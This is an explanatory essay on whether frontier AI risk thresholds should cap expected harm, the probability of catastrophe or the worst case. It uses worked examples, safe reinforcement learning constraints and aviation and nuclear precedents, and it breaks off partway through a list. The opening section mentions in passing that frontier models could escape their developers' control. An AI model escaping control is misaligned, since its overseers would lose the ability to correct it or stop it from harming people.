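# Do frontier AI risk thresholds limit expected harm, probability or the worst case?

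## What a risk threshold is and the three forms it can take

A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk, stated in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation and nuclear power regulators have used such limits for decades. AI companies and governments now set related limits for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, because these models could help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or could escape their developers' control. A threshold can cap the average harm, the probability of a catastrophe, or the worst harm that could occur. A model can meet two of these limits and exceed the third, so it is unclear which models a rule forbids unless the rule states which form it uses.

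### Why companies and governments set thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the British government's definition of frontier AI: highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models. Which models qualify changes as the field advances. The paper's examples in 2024 were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, all of which newer models have since overtaken. A law needs a definition that is easier to check. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning by the developer.

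Koessler and colleagues argue that much of the danger could come from a small number of company decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a finished model. With each decision, the company accepts some risk, even if nobody states how much. In their example, a company that releases a system might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor succeeds in acquiring a biological weapon. They want the limit fixed beforehand because a company that already has a risk estimate has strong incentives to find the risk acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, also supports setting thresholds in advance. Its issue brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* notes that severe chemical, biological and cyber risks may take significant resources and lead time to address, and that safety decisions may become ad hoc without predefined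 thresholds.

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Under the commitments, each company could base its thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the deployment context.

Governments also use thresholds to decide who must comply with a rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses them mainly in this role and acknowledges that drawing a sharp line is awkward when most risks vary continuously. Where that line falls may soon matter more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would give the federal government power to block dangerous models. Officials with that power would need a way to decide how much danger justifies blocking a model.

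### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Rules for frontier AI measure three different things, and only one of them is risk.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model falls under extra rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set reporting duties at 10^26. Compute thresholds are practical because a developer can count operations and forecast the count before training begins. But the count is a poor guide to danger, and a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. Frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that pace it grows tenfold, the difference between the European and American figures, in about 20 months. Developers can also gain capability while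 staying below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that every existing regime counts training computation and ignores the computation a model uses when it answers. A capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass may need only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons at length. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look.

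A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which stronger safeguards are required, such as the ability to give clear instructions for synthesising a lethal and transmissible pathogen. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, and the Frontier Model Forum calls them the most common type of threshold in the industry. The US government now has a capability threshold too. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires the director of the National Security Agency to determine when a model counts as a "covered frontier model", using classified tests of cyber ability. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House finalised the accompanying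 voluntary framework in August but did not release it.

A model's ability is more closely related to harm than its compute is, and developers can test for it before release. But risk also depends on the number of malicious actors, their skill and willingness, and the state of society's defences. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, conclude that capability thresholds primarily capture the possibility of harm and often neglect outside factors that affect the size of the risk.

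A risk threshold limits the harm itself. Koessler and colleagues give a template: a model may raise the chance that cybercriminals use it to do a given amount of economic damage, but only by a set number of percentage points. Such a limit can use the same units for cyberattacks and pandemics, so a company can hold both to one standard. It also lets the company choose the cheapest safeguard that works. But it depends on estimates of risk, which for AI are still highly unreliable. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues advised companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

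A rule based on likelihood and severity still leaves open how to combine the two. Koessler and colleagues' cybercrime template caps a probability, but elsewhere in the same paper they suggest the expected number of fatalities, which is an average, as a common unit. Ziosi and colleagues describe safety-critical industries as measuring harm by severity times likelihood, also an average, but then give aviation's cap on the probability of a catastrophic failure as an example. A little notation shows how these rules differ.

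### The three forms

Let L be the harm that follows from a decision, such as releasing a model. Here L is the number of deaths, but it could also be dollars of damage. Nobody knows L when making the decision, so L has a range of possible values, each with some probability.

An **expected-harm limit** requires

E[L] ≤ c.

E[L] is the expected value of L, calculated by multiplying each possible number of deaths by its probability and adding the results. The cap c is the largest expected value that the rule allows.

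A **probability limit** requires

P(L ≥ s) ≤ p.

A threshold can limit the probability of a catastrophe by requiring that P(L ≥ s) ≤ p, where L is the harm, s is the severity floor (the size at which an event counts as a catastrophe), and p is the highest acceptable chance of one. In optimisation, this is called a chance constraint.

A **worst-case bound** requires

L ≤ m in every scenario of a stated set.

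Here m is the largest harm that the rule allows in any single scenario. Once the set of scenarios has been chosen, the rule does not use probabilities, so an unlikely scenario in the set counts as much as a likely one. Scenarios outside the set have no effect on the result.

Suppose a regulator adopts one limit of each form: at most 20 expected deaths, at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 or more deaths, and at most 10,000 deaths in the worst case. Suppose also that the set of scenarios includes everything that could happen under three options. Option A causes 500 deaths for certain. Option B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 5,000 deaths, and Option C has a 1 in a billion chance of causing a billion deaths. Otherwise, B and C cause no harm.

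| Option | Expected deaths (limit 20) | Chance of 1,000 or more deaths (limit 1 in 10,000) | Worst case (limit 10,000) | Limit it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 500 deaths for certain | 500 | 0 | 500 | Expected harm |
| B: 1 in 1,000 chance of 5,000 deaths | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | Probability |
| C: 1 in a billion chance of a billion deaths | 1 | 1 in a billion | 1 billion | Worst case |

Option A's expected deaths are 25 times the cap, but it can never count as a catastrophe because 500 deaths is below the severity floor. Option B uses only a quarter of the allowance for expected deaths, but its catastrophe is ten times as likely as the probability limit allows. Option C is well within both of those limits, and its one bad outcome is 100,000 times less likely than the probability limit allows. However, that outcome would exceed the worst-case bound by a factor of 100,000.

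The three measures disagree about how the options rank as well as which ones pass, so which option is safest depends on the measure. C has the fewest expected deaths and A the most, but C also has the most severe worst case and A the least severe. B has the highest chance of a catastrophe.

### How the forms are linked

A probability is itself an expected value. Define a new cost that equals 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it does not. Its average is 1 times the probability of the catastrophe plus 0 times the probability of escaping it, which is just the probability. In symbols, with 1{L ≥ s} for this all-or-nothing cost (mathematicians call it an indicator),

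P(L ≥ s) = E[1{L ≥ s}].

So a probability limit is an expected-harm limit on a cruder measure of harm. The recoding throws away two kinds of information. Everything below the floor becomes 0, which is how Option A escapes with 500 deaths. Everything at or above the floor becomes 1, so that 1,000 deaths and a billion deaths weigh the same. (A tail average, the mean harm within a stated worst fraction of outcomes, keeps the size of the disaster in view.)

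An expected-harm limit also yields a probability limit, through a result called Markov's inequality. Because L is never negative, it is always at least as large as s times the all-or-nothing cost: if the catastrophe does not happen the product is 0, and if it does the product is s, which L has by definition reached. Taking averages of both sides gives E[L] ≥ s × P(L ≥ s), or

P(L ≥ s) ≤ E[L] / s.

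A cap of 20 expected deaths therefore guarantees that the chance of 1,000 or more deaths is at most 20 / 1,000, or 2%. That is 200 times the regulator's limit of 1 in 10,000. The bound can't be tightened without more information, because a decision with a 2% chance of exactly 1,000 deaths, and no harm otherwise, has 20 expected deaths. To guarantee the 1 in 10,000 limit by capping only expected deaths, the regulator would have to lower c to 1,000 / 10,000, or 0.1 expected deaths.

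A single probability limit does not bound expected harm, because it doesn't restrict how bad a catastrophe could be. The average can therefore be arbitrarily large. Even with the worst-case bound added, expected harm can far exceed its limit. For example, a decision might cause 999 deaths almost for certain, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing 10,000 instead. It would satisfy both the probability limit and the worst-case bound in the example, yet cause just under 1,000 deaths on average, about 50 times the expected-harm limit. Almost all of that average comes from harm below the floor for a catastrophe.

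Several probability limits together can cap expected harm. When L counts deaths, the expected number of deaths equals the sum of the probabilities of at least one death, at least two deaths, at least three, and so on. If a regulator caps each of these probabilities, and the caps shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, the expected number of deaths can't exceed that sum.

The worst-case bound implies the other two only if m is small enough and the set of scenarios is complete. If no possible outcome exceeds 20 deaths, the average can't exceed 20 either, and the chance of 1,000 deaths is zero. With m at 10,000, as in the example, the bound would still hold if 10,000 deaths were certain.

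### The formal versions in reinforcement learning

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have had to define such limits precisely enough for a computer to apply them. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning adds a constraint that the agent must satisfy. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sorts the common constraints into seven types. In its notation, each step of a run can have a safety cost between 0 and 1, and ξ (xi) is the threshold.

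| Constraint in the survey | What must hold | Nearest form |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative | The average total cost of a run is at most ξ | Expected-harm limit |
| State | The average number of visits to unsafe states is at most ξ | Expected-harm limit with a cost of 0 or 1 |
| Joint chance | The probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in the run is at most ξ | Probability limit |
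| Expected instantaneous | The average cost at each step is at most that step's own threshold | Expected-harm limit, step by step |
| Almost-sure cumulative | The total cost of a run is at most ξ with probability 1 | Worst-case bound |
| Almost-sure instantaneous, fixed threshold | The cost at every step is at most ξ with probability 1 | Worst-case bound, step by step |
| Almost-sure instantaneous, varying threshold | The cost at every step is at most that step's own threshold with probability 1 | Worst-case bound, step by step |

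The cumulative and state constraints can also discount later steps, so that costs further in the future count for less.

An almost-sure constraint is similar to a worst-case bound but not identical. It still depends on a probability distribution, and it doesn't cover outcomes to which that distribution gives a probability of zero. Option C would violate it, because 1 in a billion is more than zero. A worst-case bound over a stated set of scenarios uses no distribution and takes the set as given. An older survey by Garcia and Fernández, which Wachi and colleagues cite, put worst-case criteria and constraints in separate categories.

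Wachi and colleagues also prove how the types of constraint relate. They call one constraint a conservative approximation of another if every way of acting that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Joint chance constraints are hard to solve directly, so researchers often replace them with a cap on the expected number of visits to unsafe states. This is safe because the chance of at least one visit can never exceed the expected number of visits. This is Markov's inequality again with s set to 1, and the same reasoning bounds the risk from a series of separate decisions. However, the substitute can forbid behaviour that the original would have allowed, just as a cap of 0.1 expected deaths forbids many decisions that carry no risk of catastrophe.

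Stricter forms also tend to reduce performance. Wachi and colleagues write that almost-sure constraints usually achieve a higher level of safety but a lower reward. They recommend none of the seven formulations for general use and say the choice depends on how much safety the problem requires. The logic of their results applies to AI regulation, since the inequalities hold for any uncertain harm. Their practical methods are harder to apply, because an agent can often repeat a task many times while its designers record the harm, whereas a company releases a given model once.

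### Form, level and evidence

Arguments about thresholds often run together three separate choices: the form of the limit, its level, and the evidence used to test it.

The level is the set of numbers, here c, s, p and m. Changing the level can partly imitate a change of form. If the regulator in the example cut the expected-harm limit from 20 deaths to 0.1, that limit alone would reject Options A, B and C. But it would also reject a decision certain to cause one death, and it would still approve a 1 in 100 billion chance of a billion deaths, because the expected harm is 0.01 deaths. Any expected-harm limit above zero would allow a risk of a billion deaths if the probability were low enough.

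A number for L has no meaning until someone decides what L includes. Koessler and colleagues discuss the options at length. A limit needs a period, and 12 months would suit the business calendar but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. It also needs a territory, which for AI may have to be the whole world. Finally, L may be the residual risk, meaning all the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, or the marginal risk, meaning only what this model adds to the risk that others already pose. These choices arise under each of the three forms, and a lenient choice on any of them can make a strict-looking limit lenient in practice.

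Evidence is whatever a company or regulator uses to judge whether a model meets the limit, such as test results, expert estimates or records of past incidents. A capability threshold is often a form of evidence. In the procedure that Koessler and colleagues propose, a company first states its risk threshold, then maps the ways a model could lead to harm, and then finds the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. The resulting ability test is a practical proxy for the risk threshold.

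The form of a threshold determines how much a company must know beyond the test results. If tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, a company applying an expected-harm limit must estimate how many people would try, how many would succeed, and how many deaths would follow across the whole range of outcomes. Under a probability limit, it must estimate only the chance that deaths reach the severity floor. A worst-case bound requires no probabilities, but the company needs a defensible ceiling on deaths in each listed scenario. For a transmissible pathogen, that ceiling may be harder to find than an average.

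Published frameworks seldom make clear which of these tasks the developer has taken on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats each capability threshold in one company's framework as an implicit risk tolerance. It quotes the threshold for cyberattacks, which refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Expected harm" suggests an average and "severe scale" suggests a minimum severity, but the phrase gives no number for either.

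## The case for limiting expected harm

The argument for limiting expected harm comes mainly from cost-benefit analysis, which economists and regulators use to decide how much to spend on preventing harm. Unlike a limit on probability or on the worst case, a limit on expected harm fully accounts for both the likelihood and the size of a disaster.

*Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006), by the American judge Richard Posner, illustrated the method with a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century on average, or 2,500 a year. Posner argued that warning systems and public education would be worth buying if they could cut that toll substantially at moderate cost. Moving people away from the coast would save more lives, but he expected the cost to exceed the benefit in most places. People pay for protection every year, so they should compare its annual cost with the average of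 2,500 deaths a year, not with the 250,000 deaths from a single tsunami.

The same calculation can reveal a serious risk even when a typical year brings no harm. In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book on catastrophe, Parson (2007) put the expected toll from asteroid impacts at 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, almost all from the largest and rarest impacts.

Calculating expected harm can also make a tiny probability look less reassuring. Before a new particle collider opened in New York State in 2000, one group of physicists calculated that the chance of it destroying the Earth over ten years was below 2 in 100 million, which they called a safe and stringent bound. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2002) multiplied that bound by the world's population of 6 billion and got up to 120 expected deaths. Kent stressed that the true risk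 could have been zero, but argued that the bound alone was not reassuring. No government would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, and a gamble with the same average is at least as bad for anyone who dislikes risk. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd".

A common unit also helps a company decide where to spend its safety budget. Suppose it can afford one of two safeguards. The first halves a 1 in 1,000 chance of a cyberattack that kills 5,000 people, which prevents 2.5 expected deaths. The second halves a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic that kills a million, which prevents 5. The second safeguard saves twice as many lives on average. But if the company only wanted to reduce the chance of 1,000 or more deaths, it would choose the first, which lowers that chance 100 times as much.

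### A release decision with numbers

Cost-benefit analysis goes further than a limit on expected harm because it also counts what people gain by taking the risk. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* argues that society should often reduce catastrophic risks to efficient levels rather than try to eliminate them. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2024) expresses hope that AI capability thresholds will eventually be based on public analysis of threats, safeguards, costs and benefits. Anthropic's safety framework already provides for a risk-benefit determination.

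Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a model that would bring $5 billion in benefits but might lead to a catastrophe that kills a million people. If the company values each life at $10 million, the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. An extra safeguard would cost $0.2 billion and halve the probability of the catastrophe. The company can release the model as it is, release it with the safeguard, or hold it back for a net benefit of zero.

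| Chance of catastrophe without the safeguard | Expected deaths without the safeguard | Net benefit without the safeguard | Net benefit with the safeguard | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $4.9 billion | $4.75 billion | Release as it is |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $4 billion | $4.3 billion | Release with the safeguard |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | −$5 billion | −$0.2 billion | Hold back |

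In the middle row, for example, the expected loss without the safeguard is $10 trillion divided by 10,000, or $1 billion. The safeguard costs $0.2 billion and halves that expected loss.

Each tenfold change in the assumed probability changes the best option. The safeguard is worth its cost once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 in 25,000, and the company should hold the model back once it exceeds about 1 in 1,040. Published forecasts of AI catastrophe differ by much more than those two figures do.

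The value placed on a life matters just as much. According to a hostile review in Mises Daily, Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, or about $100,000 for each of the 6 billion people then alive. At that price, the company should release the model without the safeguard even if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 1,000. Parson agreed with Posner that catastrophic risks deserve more attention, but found that Posner had applied his framework thinly and unevenly, and that his conclusions relied on separate arguments about each risk.

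A fixed cap on expected harm can also give a different result from a full cost-benefit analysis. In the middle row, 50 expected deaths remain with the safeguard in place, which is more than the cap of 20 in the earlier example. Under the cost-benefit analysis, up to 480 expected deaths would be acceptable in exchange for the $4.8 billion that remains after paying for the safeguard. Anyone who finds that trade unacceptable has a reason to keep a fixed cap, even though it will sometimes block a release whose benefits exceed its expected costs.

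### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers usually estimate losses from past claims, but there are none for an AI catastrophe. The United States faced a similar problem with terrorism after September 11, 2001. In 2002, Congress created a programme under which the government shares extreme terrorism losses with private insurers. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, want the government to copy one part of that programme, its annual "data call".

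Each year the US Treasury describes a hypothetical attack, and all but the smallest insurers must estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash and assumes that cloud service returns within 168 hours. Insurers then estimate property damage, economic losses and disability claims, and work out how much they and the government would each pay. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, total losses exceeded $240 billion. The whole programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

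Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off further disasters, unlike the local attacks in most data calls. But they argue that a biological weapon or a cyberattack would cause kinds of damage that insurers already know how to estimate, whether or not AI was involved. They also note that terrorism seemed impossible to insure in autumn 2001. They expect the exercise to calm some fears, because underwriters would give little weight to the least plausible scenarios.

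Insurers report the size of a loss in the terrorism data call, but calculating expected harm also requires its probability. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate both. One team would write a detailed account of a catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate its probability and cost. An agency would then combine the results with earlier estimates, publish them and commission another scenario. GovAI, a research institute, has tried something similar for a single danger. Its report *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* is meant to help decision-makers judge what a model's test results imply about the risk of a lone attacker starting an epidemic.

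Such estimates cover only the disasters that someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. Each round of scenarios moves some catastrophes from the third group to the second, but until the third group is empty, a total based on the known scenarios will leave out part of the expected harm. The paper's mathematical model also assumes that the average loss from a catastrophe is finite, which the economist Martin Weitzman gave a reason to doubt.

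### When rare outcomes dominate the average

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of a disaster falls slowly as its size increases. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing 1,000 deaths, and each tenfold increase in the death toll, up to a billion, makes the disaster five times less likely. The seven possible disasters then contribute 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6, 3.2 and 6.4 expected deaths, for a total of 12.7. Just over half of the total comes from the billion-death disaster, which has a probability of about 1 in 156 million.

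If each tenfold increase in deaths is four times less likely instead of five, the total rises to about 41 expected deaths, and the model fails the limit of 20 that it had passed. A regulator could not determine from any experiment or historical record which of the two assumptions is right. If deaths had no upper limit, the total would be infinite under both.

Weitzman found a similar problem in the economics of climate change. His "dismal theorem", in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), concerns how much a society should give up today to have a little more in a possible future disaster.

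1. Future growth follows a probability distribution whose spread nobody knows. Economists must estimate the spread from a limited amount of data. Allowing for error in that estimate makes extreme outcomes more likely. A thin-tailed bell curve, for instance, turns into a distribution with heavy tails.
2. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. In Weitzman's model, that value rises exponentially with the scale of the disaster, while the probability of the disaster falls only as a power of its scale.
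3. The exponential increase eventually outweighs the fall in probability. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption therefore has no upper limit, and the society should be willing to give up almost everything it has now to secure one.

Weitzman made the answer finite by assuming a minimum level of consumption, which he tied to the value a society places on its own survival. But the answer then depended heavily on that value, which nobody knows. Other ways to remove the infinity, such as ignoring outcomes beyond some cutoff, have the same weakness. He thought the problem disappears only if we have strong prior knowledge that total damage is limited.

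In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, William Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem depends on very strong assumptions. One is that the loss of welfare becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. A society that accepted this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^20. He argued that real societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

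Nordhaus also showed that heavy tails alone are not enough. In a simplified version of the model, let k measure how quickly the probability of a disaster falls with its size, and let α measure how strongly people dislike risk. The expected value is finite whenever

α < k + 1.

To estimate k, Nordhaus studied falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Most of his estimates were around 4, but for the very worst declines k was about 2.4. Even with a k of 3, the theorem would apply only if α were at least 4, which he considered higher than people normally show. Weitzman had used 2 as a plausible value for α. Nordhaus concluded that rare outcomes can matter a great deal, but that nobody had yet found a real case in which they made the expected value infinite.

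His data are weak evidence about a global catastrophe, because they describe national crises during which other countries could still trade and send aid. A limit on expected deaths avoids the infinity more simply, because no disaster can kill more people than are alive. That ceiling disappears if the limit also counts people who would never be born. Including Kent's rough estimate of those future lives makes the harm from extinction about 10 million times as large.

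Weitzman's other point, that the answer depends on numbers nobody knows, applies even when the average is finite. In the example above, changing the assumption from five to four more than tripled the expected deaths but raised the chance of 1,000 or more deaths by only about 7%. A critic would therefore call the probability more reliable, but the change also made a billion deaths almost four times as likely, and a good measure of risk should reflect that. Even so, a regulator would struggle to prove that a model meets a limit on expected harm. Expected harm is easier to use for comparing safeguards against the same danger, because an error in the estimated size of the disaster affects both sides of the comparison.

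### Who bears the harm

In the release example, the company and its customers receive most of the $5 billion, while the million deaths could occur anywhere. The calculation gives the same answer whether the victims accepted the risk, had never heard of the model, or had opposed its release. Kent raised a similar concern about comparing new dangers with natural ones. He wrote that if an industry killed 10,000 people a year who had never agreed to the risk, few would accept the defence that there are far more natural deaths.

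Nobody can compensate the dead, and no company could pay for $10 trillion in damage. This weakens economists' frequent reply that a project is worthwhile if the people who gain could compensate those who lose. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* recommends liability, regulation and taxes based on risk, with insurance for losses that would otherwise go uncompensated. These measures can give a developer a reason to reduce the danger it creates by making it pay for that danger, but they do not give the people at risk a say in the decision.

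A regulator could also limit the risk to each person. Kent cites British rules for nuclear waste sites, which require the annual risk of serious harm to the most exposed people to stay below 1 in 100,000. Such a limit prevents an operator from placing a large risk on a few neighbours to benefit everyone else, but it offers much less protection when the danger is global. If a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths, and the risk is spread evenly over 8 billion people, each person has a 1 in 80 million chance of dying. A limit on individual risk would therefore allow the release, even though it carries 100 expected deaths.

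### Variable damage under an average limit

Two decisions can have the same expected harm even if one causes steady damage and the other alternates between none and a great deal. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a small decision problem. At each step, an agent can go left or right. Going left earns one unit of reward, causes one unit of damage and returns the agent to the start. Going right ends the run.

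They compared two rules. The first capped total damage at 5 in every run. The best policy was to go left five times and then right, so damage was always exactly 5. The second capped average damage at a level c. The policy they used for it went left with probability c / (1 + c) at every step, whatever had happened before. Its average damage was exactly c, but damage varied widely between runs.

The damage varies widely between runs. If c is 5, the agent goes left with probability 5/6 each time, so about 17% of runs cause no damage, about 33% cause more than 5 units, and nearly 3% cause 20 or more.

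An average limit allows this policy but does not require it. Going left exactly five times also causes 5 units of damage on average and earns the same average reward, so the agent could satisfy the second rule without any variation. But the second rule gives the agent no reason to prefer the steady policy. Someone who cares only about total damage over many runs would not mind. A company releases a given model only once, though, so good runs cannot offset a bad one.

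Supporters of expected harm can respond by giving large disasters more than proportional weight. If the rule squares the damage before averaging it, the steady policy scores 25 and the random one scores 55, so a limit of 25 would allow only the steady policy. Kent's argument about risk aversion supports this kind of adjustment. However, the adjustment also makes the result depend more on the rarest and largest disasters. In the heavy-tailed example with the factor of five, the billion-death disaster accounts for half of the expected deaths but about 95% of the average when deaths are squared.

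## The case for limiting the probability of catastrophe

A regulator who limits the probability of catastrophe does not have to estimate how far harm might exceed the severity floor. Aviation and nuclear regulators use probability limits, but they have always combined them with other rules.

### One in a billion per flight-hour

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts aircraft system failures by severity and sets lower probability limits for the more severe ones. Its guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines four classes of failure that affect safety.

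| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

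The last row limits the probability of any failure that kills two or more people. The limit is the same whether the failure kills two people or everyone on a full airliner.

The figure of 1 in a billion comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them, so they wanted fewer than one severe accident caused by systems per 10 million flight-hours. Checking every hazard against a combined total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each a hundredth of the total, or 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The figure therefore applies to one type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. It also rests on an accident record, which AI developers do not have for catastrophes.

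The FAA can reject a design that meets the probability limit if experience indicates that the failure can occur. Manufacturers must also assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. This requirement is closer to a worst-case bound than to a limit on probability.

The FAA exempts some equipment from probability limits, including escape equipment and emergency lighting. So many factors can lead to an evacuation that the FAA could not define suitable scenarios for this equipment, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. An AI regulator could make the same argument about misuse, since there are at least as many ways to misuse a general-purpose model as there are factors that can lead to an evacuation.

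### The British nuclear limits

In February 1988 Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published a comparison of nuclear risks with other risks, because it believed the public should have an accurate account of them. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the approach to other industries. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) keeps the resulting figures in its latest consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026).

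For a member of the public, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. For workers, the upper figure is 1 in 1,000. A risk between the two figures is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 imposes this duty at every level of risk, but ONR tells its inspectors not to seek improvements below the lower figure.

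These figures apply to the risk to an individual. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, ONR has two separate figures, 1 in 100,000 a year and 1 in 10 million a year, which apply to the combined risk of all such accidents at a site.

An old plant may keep running even above the upper figures if its operator has a plan to reduce the risk and can show that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term. Otherwise, ONR considers shutting the plant down.

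HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, explained how inspectors applied the duty at chemical plants and other major hazard sites. ("ALARP" stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".) The operator first lists further ways to reduce the risk. It must then adopt each reasonable measure unless the cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It suggested multiplying the benefit by a factor that starts at 1 and rises, perhaps to 10, as the risk approaches the unacceptable level. Suppose a new valve would prevent 0.2 expected deaths over its lifetime, a benefit of £330,000. An operator whose risk is just above the broadly acceptable level might have to spend about that much on the valve, while one whose risk is close to the unacceptable level might have to spend up to £3.3 million. HSE admitted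 it did not know how the factor should rise between those points.

British practice therefore uses expected harm as well as probability. Probability limits set the top and bottom of the range, and a cost-benefit test weighted towards safety applies between them.

### Stricter limits for larger accidents

A frequency-severity curve, usually called an F-N curve, shows how often accidents of different sizes are likely to happen. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least N people. The regulator draws a limit line on the same chart, and the curve for a plant must stay below the line at every point. The single requirement P(L ≥ s) ≤ p becomes a series of requirements:

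P(L ≥ n) ≤ p(n) for every n,

where p(n) falls as the number of deaths n rises.

A steeper line means a stronger aversion to large accidents. HSE drew its line through a single point, an accident that kills 50 or more people once in 5,000 years. The permitted frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, p(n) = 0.01 / n, so an accident ten times as large must be ten times as rare. Koessler and colleagues describe a steeper line from the Dutch nuclear industry, p(n) = 0.001 / n², under which an accident ten times as large must be 100 times as rare.

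The table extends both lines far beyond the accidents that the regulators had in mind.

| Deaths, at least | British line, per year | Dutch line, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10^15 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 10^21 |

Each line also caps expected deaths, as a series of probability limits can. If the Dutch line applied from the first death upwards, it would cap them at about 0.0016 a year, even if there were no limit to how many people an accident could kill. The British line gives a finite cap only because the world's population is finite, and with 8 billion people that cap is about 0.23 deaths a year.

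Regulators disagree about how steep the line should be. HSE cited research that questioned giving large accidents extra weight, and it told inspectors to use the unweighted expected number of deaths when judging how much an operator should do to reduce risk.

Regulators disagree even more about how high a probability to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the frequencies that regulators accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths. British rules on transporting dangerous substances accepted 1 in a million a year, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels accepted 1 in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times lower.

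### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues advise basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds. This has a precedent in the US, where nuclear regulators use safety goals to decide which protective measures to require.

1. The company sets the risk threshold. It decides which scenarios count, and then how much risk to accept given the benefits, the cost of safeguards and the uncertainty. A threshold that covers fewer scenarios should be stricter. US regulators once limited the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast during a rocket launch to 30 in a million each. They later replaced the three limits with a combined one of 1 in 10,000, which is close to their sum.
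2. It builds risk models, which trace the paths from a model's abilities to harm. A complete set would cover every path, but the first versions may cover only a few important ones.
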